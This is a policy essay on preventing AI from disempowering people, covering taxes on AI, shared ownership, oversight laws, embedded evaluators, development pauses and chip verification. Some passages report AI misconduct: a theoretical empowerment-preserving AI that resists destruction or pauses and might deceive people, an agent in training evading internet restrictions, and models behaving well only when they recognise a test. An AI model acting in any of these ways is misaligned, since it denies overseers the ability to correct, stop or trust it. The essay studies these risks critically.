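People can lose influence because nobody needs their work, and safeguards against misuse don't help them. Most proposals to help them start with money, because a government can replace a wage more easily than the bargaining power that came with it.

### Taxing AI when people buy it

A government that wants to support people without wages must first replace the taxes on those wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, prove that the most a government can raise by taxing labour shrinks towards zero as capital takes over national income. If $\alpha$ is capital's share of income and $\varepsilon$ measures how far people cut their taxable work when the tax rises, the ceiling is

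$$\frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{output}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the ceiling falls from 46% of output to under 10% as capital's share of income rises from 40% to 90%. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no say in the paper.

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes, such as value-added tax, as long as people still do most of the buying. A consumption tax held at a steady rate applies to money from any source once someone spends it, and it discourages investment less than a tax on machines does. Many countries already have the systems to collect consumption taxes, though parliaments would have to raise the rates. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so the tax would burden them most unless the government returned the money in equal payments.

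A token tax is a consumption tax on AI. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and developers often charge by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that billed a customer $20 would owe $2 to the government of the customer's country, wherever the model ran. Countries without a leading AI company would therefore also benefit.

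Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to count the tokens to be taxed. If their count proved unreliable, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two steps, so for now the tax would need the audits, which companies are likely to resist to protect their trade secrets. A company could also avoid the cloud by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Foreign pressure is another obstacle, since the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries introduce the tax together.

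The token tax's biggest weakness for workers is that it exempts business use. Irwin and colleagues, following Korinek and Lockwood, would tax only final use, to avoid discouraging business investment. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI agents would pay nothing on their tokens, while a student who paid for a chatbot would be taxed. The paper presents the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which is meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, but the exemption leaves most of that bias in place. The tax could raise money, but it would do little to slow the replacement of workers.

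In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that it becomes optimal to start taxing AI used in production when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones.

### The same income, paid in two ways

A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a policy survey published by Growiec and colleagues in September 2026, reports that trials have generally found little effect on people's willingness to work and some improvement in their wellbeing. No country has adopted a basic income permanently. In a fast-growing economy, a fixed payment would shrink relative to average income. If $10,000 a year were a fifth of average income today, it would be 0.4% after average income had grown fiftyfold. A government would therefore have to tie the payment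 to total output or to income from capital, and the owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for slower increases.

A basic income makes people rely more on the state to protect them than shared ownership does. Suppose every adult in two countries receives $10,000 a year. The first country taxes AI companies and pays the money out of its budget. The second has given every adult $200,000 of shares, which earn 5%. The first government can cut everyone's payment in its next budget, or exclude people with criminal records and then make it a crime to protest. The second would have to take people's property, and they could go to court.

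How secure people's income from a public fund is depends on who legally owns the shares. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the dividend was legally a yearly transfer that needed the legislature's approval like any other spending.

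Individual accounts aren't completely safe either. In 2010, Hungary's government told about three million people that they would lose future state pension rights unless they moved their private pension savings to the state, and nearly all of them did. The government could pressure these savers because they also depended on it for state pensions. People who lived mainly on their own shares would be harder to pressure.

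Governments could build up shared ownership in several ways. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes, which would give the public ownership in generative AI companies. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Garman to make large companies transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Companies might move abroad to avoid this, so Garman suggests basing their contributions on their sales in the country. Companies can also adopt a windfall clause, a voluntary promise to share exceptional profits. This requires no new law, but the promise is only useful if someone outside the company can enforce it.

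Growiec and colleagues think people should not be able to sell or accumulate these shares, because ownership would soon become concentrated again if they could. Russia's experience supports this view. In 1992, the government began giving citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply. However, people who can't sell their shares have less to bargain with, and their main influence as owners is their vote. If a minister appoints the managers who vote on everyone's behalf, a public fund could give the government control over AI companies and their profits. Citizens would keep more influence if they elected the fund's board or voted the shares themselves.

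### How the best policy depends on what AI can do

In their survey, Growiec and colleagues examine how these policies would affect inequality in several possible futures. Their model separates AI software from the physical capital it runs on, such as computers and robots.

| Scenario | Who receives the income in the long run | What follows for policy |
|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Workers and owners of physical capital | Inequality rises and then falls back, so temporary help may be enough |
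| AI does some essential tasks alone | The same groups, after a longer period of higher inequality | Taxes on capital and shared ownership help for longer |
| AI does all essential tasks | Almost entirely the owners of physical capital | Lasting redistribution has to reach that capital |
| AI systems also own capital | Increasingly the AI systems | People divide a shrinking share among themselves |

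In the short run, a token tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because very few people own AI companies. But software can spread almost instantly to every available computer, so computers and robots become the scarce resource and their owners receive the income. A 10% tax on AI software's income would raise 2% of national income if software earned 20% of national income, but only 0.1% if software's share fell to 1%.

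Growiec and colleagues favour either a basic income funded by taxes on capital or universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital itself. Both can spread income equally, but only universal basic capital changes who owns the machines. This matters because ownership is much less equal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, they cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They also consider taxes on land and energy, which are hard to move abroad, but natural resources account for less than 5% of income today. Their model is deliberately simple and measures inequality, so they can't use it to tell whether either policy would protect people's political power.

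Governments have to choose policies before they know which scenario they are in. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly delay taxes on AI capital until AI systems absorb much of what the economy produces, because taxing it earlier discourages investment. Irwin and colleagues want governments to legislate while they still need their citizens' support. Both arguments are reasonable, and together they favour acquiring shares early. Korinek and Lockwood describe such shares as insurance, because the shares would pay little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if it transforms the economy.

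Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing AI systems that own much of the capital as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. In their simplest case, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4% a year. Suppose AI-owned capital grows from 100 to 120 in a year. A 4% tax gives people 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to grow, so the same tax raises more the next year. With less simple assumptions about people's preferences, the best rate rises to about 11%.

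The rate is optimal only for people's consumption over time. It leaves AI systems in control of 96% of the capital, which would be a severe case of relative disempowerment even if the payments made everyone rich. It would also work only if a human government could still make those systems pay.

### Decisions reserved for people

Laws can also reserve certain decisions for humans, whatever happens to people's incomes. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and those to which the person explicitly consents. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan under either of these exceptions, she can give her side, contest the decision and ask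 for a human to intervene.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a bank could have an employee sign whatever the software recommends. European regulators say the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's highest court narrowed the loophole further by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

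Careful review is expensive, though. If each of the loan officer's 300 daily decisions took 20 minutes, the bank would need 13 officers to do her work. The bank therefore has a strong reason to keep the review superficial, especially if foreign competitors have no such rule. Legislators could limit the requirement to the most serious decisions and pay inspectors to check that the reviews are real.

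Other laws protect people's control of companies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that Delaware law requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, so an AI system can't sit on the board. Many of America's largest companies are incorporated in Delaware. Their directors could still approve nearly everything an AI system recommended, but they would keep the legal authority to stop doing so.

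Governments could also ban AI systems from owning property, so that income from their work would always belong to a person or to an organisation that people control. An AI system could try to get around this by paying someone to hold assets for it, much as criminals use front men. Investigators would then have to find out who actually controlled the assets.

Arbel and colleagues would instead give AI agents a legal form. They imagine a user whose AI assistant offers to speed up her internet connection. She accepts, and the assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Together they connect her home to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

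Arbel and colleagues' solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every official action would need a digital certificate, which the managing AI could share with other agents in limited ways, for example by letting one of them book a taxi but not buy a plane ticket. Someone harmed by an action could trace it to the company and its owners. Courts could also seize the company's assets. That threat would deter its AI managers, who would need money and computing power to pursue their goals. Arbel and colleagues believe voluntary adoption would not be enough, so legislators would have to require A-corps.

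This mechanism relies on AI systems trying to keep their resources, the same tendency that makes Bostrom and others fear they might seek power. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to lose their assets and disappear, leaving the companies whose AI managers were best at holding on to resources. Those may not be the companies that serve people best. Arbel and colleagues also suggest that an A-corp could pay a subordinate AI by letting it spend a little of the company's money on its own purposes, so some spending would no longer serve any person's wishes. Lawmakers could get part of the benefit at less risk by requiring every agent to have a registered human owner, without giving agents companies to run.

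### AI delegates and public deliberation

People could also use AI to exercise the influence they still have. An AI delegate would represent one person in many matters she has no time for. It might read every planning application in her town, object to those that would affect her and negotiate with her landlord's AI. Developers would have to build delegates that represent their users faithfully, and institutions would have to listen to these delegates. A delegate could misjudge what its user wants or quietly favour the company that made it. Even a perfect delegate would have little to bargain with if its user had no money, no vote and no work that anyone needed. The user would also no longer need to follow local affairs herself, so she might become less able to notice the delegate's mistakes.

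AI can also help a group find out what it agrees on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in 2024. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. An AI system drafted several joint statements, predicted how each member would rank them and chose the one likely to rank highest across the group. The members criticised this statement and the system revised it.

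The experiments involved 5,734 people. Group members preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together during the process. That advantage is modest, especially since the human mediators were not trained professionals. The system worked only with what people had written, so it couldn't correct a group that agreed on something false. A mediator's designers could also bias its wording. One safeguard is to publish the members' original opinions so that others can check whether the statement reflects them.

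Better deliberation increases people's influence only if someone with power acts on the result. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament called a referendum, and voters approved the change in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many of them. An AI mediator could make such assemblies cheaper and larger, but legislators would still have to commit to voting on the recommendations.

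### AI designed to preserve human power

Most AI systems try to do what a user or developer wants. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) proposes that an AI system instead try to keep people able to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without needing to know which goals they actually have.

The system first estimates $C_g$, a person's chance of achieving goal $g$ if she wanted to, with a discount for delay. It then combines these chances into a measure of her power:

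$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}.$$

If we count only eight goals and ignore delay, a person certain to achieve whichever one she chose would have a power of 3. If she had a 50% chance with each, her power would be 1. Because the measure squares the chances, a few reliable options are worth more than many doubtful ones.

To combine different people's power, the system calculates

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

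where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ determines how strongly the formula protects the weakest. With $\xi$ at 1, two people who each have a power of 3 give a total of 2. If one has 5 and the other has 1, the total falls to about 0.9, so the system would rather keep them equal. Suppose instead that everyone has a power of 1, which is like having two certain options, and $\xi$ is 10. Taking away one person's last choice would then be worse than forgoing any gain, however large, to as many as 1,023 others. The full objective also averages over time and uncertain outcomes.

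So far, Heitzig and Potham have worked out mathematically how such a system would behave in toy situations, leaving tests of a trained system to a companion paper. In one situation, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the system asks her to confirm once before it acts. By their formula, this raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96, while asking a second time would lower it slightly. In others, the system offers fewer options to people who are likely to choose badly, and commits in advance to how it will respond to orders so that people can plan.

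The most worrying result is that, in the toy model, the system usually lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it, because that would permanently end the help it gives them. It may also refuse a pause if people would lose too much power without it. The more useful such a system became, the more reason it would have to resist being switched off. People who depended on it completely might never be able to take back control, which is close to the situation the objective is meant to prevent.

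Heitzig and Potham suggest training the system to assume that it might one day fail or turn against people, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it. They acknowledge that the system might deceive people about one another if false beliefs made them more powerful by its measure. They call for independent researchers to attack the whole approach. A developer could reduce the danger by requiring the system to accept shutdown regardless of its calculations.

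### Measuring lost influence

To know whether these policies were working, a government would need to measure people's influence as well as their income. Some measures of influence already exist, but most of the ones that would track disempowerment by AI directly do not.

| Indicator | Sign of lost influence | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | It keeps falling while output grows | Yes, in national statistics |
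| Ownership of shares | A few people hold nearly everything | Yes, in household surveys |
| Link between public opinion and policy | Most people's views stop predicting which laws pass | In occasional studies |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | The proportion rises | No regular statistics |
| Money that AI systems spend without approval | The amount rises | No regular statistics |
| Errors people catch in AI recommendations | They catch fewer | Only where someone tests for it |

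Existing statistics can be misleading about people's economic influence. The labour share doesn't distinguish AI from other kinds of capital, so some researchers want to measure AI's share of national output separately. Inequality statistics could even improve as people lost control. Growiec and colleagues note that if AI systems owned a growing part of the economy, inequality among people might fall after an initial rise, because they would all be in the same stagnant part of it.

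Studies that compare policy with public opinion come closer to measuring political influence. Gilens and Page (2014) compared survey answers with what the US government did on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002. Once they accounted for the views of rich people and organised groups, the views of average citizens had almost no effect. Critics replied that rich and average Americans agree on most issues, which makes it hard to tell whose views affected policy. Because average citizens may have had little influence before AI was widely used, finding little influence today would not prove that AI was responsible. Researchers therefore need a baseline from before AI's widespread use.

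The last indicator in the table is probably the easiest to introduce. If the loan officer never rejects a recommendation, either the system is very good or she has stopped checking. Her bank could find out which by secretly adding 20 wrong recommendations a month, as airport security services test their screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. If she catches only 2 of the 20, her signature is little evidence that a loan was properly reviewed. The bank could also switch the system off for a day to see whether her office can still do the work.

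## Oversight of AI developers and limits on the pace of development

Few people outside an AI company can test it the way a bank can test a loan officer, by planting wrong recommendations to see whether the officer notices. Yet the company's systems may end up advising the bank, its regulator and the army. Governments have begun to demand more openness from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI systems. Some politicians and some of the developers' own staff also want development to slow down until oversight catches up.

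### What an overseer needs

Government inspectors can't assess a model they don't know exists, so they need information about models that companies use internally but haven't released. They also need access to the models and their records, since a company's summary of its own tests may not show how a model behaves with its safeguards switched off. They need enough technical skill to notice, for example, that a model behaved well only because it recognised the test. Finally, they need the power to stop a company from using or releasing a model, because otherwise the company could ignore their findings.

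Skill is scarce even among specialists. After the July attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Overseers who use AI to examine AI could come to depend on it much as the loan officer did.

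### The laws and the accord

The European Union's AI Act gives an overseer the most power. Since August 2025, developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations have had to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and lists loss of control among the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model or have independent experts test it, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. These powers apply to models on the European market, so it is less clear what the Commission could do about a model that a company uses only internally in California.

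California relies mainly on disclosure. Its law, in force since January 2026, puts most duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with over $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

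New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's, but companies have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban. Illinois has also adopted a law on frontier developers.

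California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every 26 minutes or so. Under the EU's rules, the same company could owe 3% of its revenue, or $600 million.

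The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which six companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor is meant to check both the monitoring and the internal team's work, and an independent committee of each company's board to review the audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

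| Instrument | Information | Access to models | Technical skill | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and incident reports | The Commission can test models | Its own staff and outside experts | Yes, on the European market |
| California's law | Published frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | No general right | Depends on the state's staff | No, only fines |
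| New York's law (from January 2027) | Much the same, with faster reports | No general right | A new specialist office | No, only fines |
| White House accord | Audit reports to the company's board | For an auditor the company hires | Depends on the auditor | Only the company itself |

The accord has become slightly more concrete since October. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditor could therefore be hired a month before there are standards to audit against. The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January.

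Governments have also started to use existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies and is expected to demand documents and testimony from their executives, Baker Botts reports. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can uncover information that a company would never publish, but it usually comes after something has gone wrong.

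### What Congress might add

Several federal bills would give the US government more power over models, but Congress has passed none of them. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the EU's rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the act would require incident reports, safety assessments and independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Covering internal use matters because an AI system could escape from a company, or help its chief executive seize power, before the public hears of the system.

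Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A shutdown would only stop copies running on computers that the company or the government can reach.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Trump can veto bills, and members of Congress disagree about whether a federal law should replace state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November, Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed letting stricter state laws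 stand, an approach called "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state's law was stricter.

Companies would prefer a single rulebook. At a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. This is a good argument about rules for every company that uses AI, but it applies less to frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act covers only companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, which few small businesses could afford. At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected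 to a proposal to block state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

### Promises that companies can rewrite

Most leading developers also publish their own safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now publishes safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

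If one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the world may get equally dangerous systems a few months later from people who take less care. Anthropic's change is reasonable on that view. But when the race is close, a company is least likely to have a significant lead and faces the strongest pressure to cut corners. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Like the two insurers that each did better by dropping human oversight, the companies may need a rule that binds all of them.

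### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with about the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could provide access and skill that American state laws mostly do not. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic argued that outsiders should see the safety evidence and publish their conclusions, because the company could not publish all of it without helping criminals or competitors.

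NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, sets out the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

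These terms are better for outsiders than the ones the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems during training, which is useful but closer to consulting than to oversight.

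OpenAI kept more control over these assessments than Altman's pledge suggested. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessment team's members and decides which of its staff they may speak to. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It acknowledged that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of credible evaluators, since nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in, but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access.

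Anthropic has carried out the central part of its pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI has started a narrower version with four. Neither company has given an evaluator the power to stop a model. If METR found a serious danger and the company ignored it, METR could tell the public, but the company could then decline to invite it back. Both companies choose who evaluates them, so an evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to soften its criticism. A law that guaranteed access and let a regulator choose the evaluators would solve much of this problem. It would also need to address how evaluators are paid, because Anthropic itself says they shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate.

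### The case for slowing down

Oversight has trouble keeping up with AI for a simple reason. New York's legislature passed its frontier law in June 2025, and the law takes effect about 18 and a half months later. AISI's estimate in February was that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate they would grow by a factor of

$$2^{18.5/4.7} \approx 15$$

between the vote and the law's first day in force. Nobody should read much into the exact number, but regulators who write rules for today's models will probably be enforcing them on much more capable ones.

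Employees of AI companies have called for slower development in an open letter. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a more detailed proposal. He wrote that AI was starting to help build its own successors across the industry, which could speed up progress further. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies coordinate on the pace of development and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because the rest depends on others. Companies that agreed with each other to delay releases might also break competition law, so they would probably need a government's permission.

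Slower AI development would help with several of the mechanisms that could disempower people. Researchers would have more time to detect misaligned goals. Legislators could decide whom military robots should obey before armies bought them, and a public fund could acquire shares before wages fell. Workers who wanted to resist would still have jobs, so they could withhold their labor. However, a pause on new frontier models wouldn't stop companies from replacing staff with the models they already have, so it would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment than to prevent an AI takeover.

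Some AI developers share these worries. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes a November essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path", but he still runs AI development at Meta, which is on that path.

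### What the companies have actually paused

The companies have paused some of their work, each time for safety problems they had found in their own systems. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

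These pauses show that companies can stop despite competition. But they were brief, and each company decided for itself when to stop and what was safe enough to resume. OpenAI has since had outsiders test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so shelving the earlier model only delayed the series. A pause long enough for governments to pass laws would cost a company far more, and none has tried one alone.

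### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Other proposals would take the decision away from companies. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal agency to protect the public. Crowell & Moring report that the bill's definition includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep operating when someone tries to shut it down. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban models that can improve themselves until safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

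The Sanders–Casar definition describes abilities people have reason to fear, but would be hard to apply. AI already speeds up some research, and the July breaches involved unauthorised access, so a court would have to decide how much of each ability counts. A broad reading could cover models already on sale, while a narrow one might not cover any model until it was too late to prevent harm. Enforcing the ban would also require inspections inside companies, because a prohibition on release does not stop a company from using a superintelligent system itself. That could leave the system's owner with exclusive access to the strongest AI, which Forethought considers one of the main conditions for a coup.

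### The case against slowing down

Delay has a price if AI would have cured diseases or made people richer. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that each year of delay costs six million lives. If the alternative were extinction, a one-year delay would still save more lives on average as long as it reduced the risk by more than

$$\frac{6 \text{ million}}{8.2 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.07\%.$$

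The comparison is harder for disempowerment, because people who had lost control might live long and comfortable lives. Someone who cares mostly about health and income could reasonably accept more of that risk than someone who cares mostly about self-government. A year's delay also may not reduce the risk at all, because chip factories would keep running during a pause. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, it would be four times as large at the end of a two-year ban on large training runs, and progress could then be faster than before. Covering chips in the limit as well, or relaxing it gradually, would reduce this problem.

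Rivals could also keep developing AI during a pause. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and said in the same interview that China was probably many years behind in chips. If he is right about chips, American companies could slow down for some months without losing their lead. But a country with worse chips can still produce strong models by using more of them, copying others or finding more efficient methods, so nobody knows exactly how long the United States could pause and stay ahead.

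Regulation might protect large companies from competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety concerns to win rules that would act as an anti-competitive "moat". A $5 million audit would take 0.025% of a large company's $20 billion revenue, but 10% of a start-up's $50 million. Rules that apply only above a high threshold of computing or revenue mostly spare start-ups, though they may discourage a growing company from crossing it. Ferguson's warning is most relevant when the leaders of the largest companies ask for regulation. Their interest in limiting competition is a good reason to examine the rules they propose, but it has no bearing on whether the dangers are real.

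The objection most closely connected to disempowerment is that the authority to pause AI development gives power to whoever holds it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend one company's model while allowing a competitor's. A president could use that authority to punish a developer that refused to help with surveillance or to reward one that cooperated, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this concern more than theoretical. The law could reduce the danger by requiring published reasons, quick court review and an expiry date for any suspension, and by applying the same technical test to every company, including those that work for the government. These limits would not help much if the government paused private companies while continuing its own secret project.

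However, a weak regulator would leave the same power with fewer people, in private companies. Until a government can stop a dangerous model, only the company that owns it can, and most of the people affected have no vote in that company's decisions.

### Could countries check each other?

An international limit would help with the problem of rivals, but only if countries could detect cheating. Most proposals focus on chips because training a frontier model takes many of them. Consider a limit of $10^{26}$ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. To reach the limit in 90 days, a developer would need

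$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 90 \times 86{,}400} \approx 32{,}000 \text{ chips}.$$

A data center that draws roughly 50 megawatts, including cooling, uses about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a site of that size. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could begin with a register of each chip's first owner.

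Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training, and they would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If a country had declared 3.2 million chips and secretly used 32,000 of them, or 1%, a random check of 300 would include at least one of those with probability

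$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

That figure holds only if the check always recognises forbidden work, which nobody has demonstrated at the scale of a large data centre. Inspectors can measure the radiation from a uranium sample, but a chip running a chatbot looks much like a chip training a new model. The check would also have to protect trade secrets and military work, and both sides would need to trust the equipment used.

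Random sampling can't find chips that a country never declared. Lau and colleagues report that US officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, over suspected smuggling of restricted chips. A country that made its own chips could hide them more easily, so American export controls may make a future agreement harder to verify if they push China to build its own supply. Better training methods would also weaken any fixed limit on computing. If the computing needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could train one with about 3,600 chips instead of 32,000.

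Checking where a chip is may be easier than checking what it does. A trusted server can send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make the signal travel faster. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has started to require some overseas cloud companies to verify their chips' locations. This is useful practice, but it enforces one country's export rules on overseas customers, so it doesn't show that two rivals would let each other inspect their data centres.

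Export controls already influence how much computing China can use. Licensing records released in November show that by May the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. If each matched an H100, together they could perform $10^{26}$ operations in less than four days. Chinese developers had also been getting around the controls by renting restricted chips in other countries, which the department restricted on 16 November. These measures might slow China, but they don't limit AI development by American companies, so China has little reason to see them as a shared limit.

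### Where the US–China talks stand

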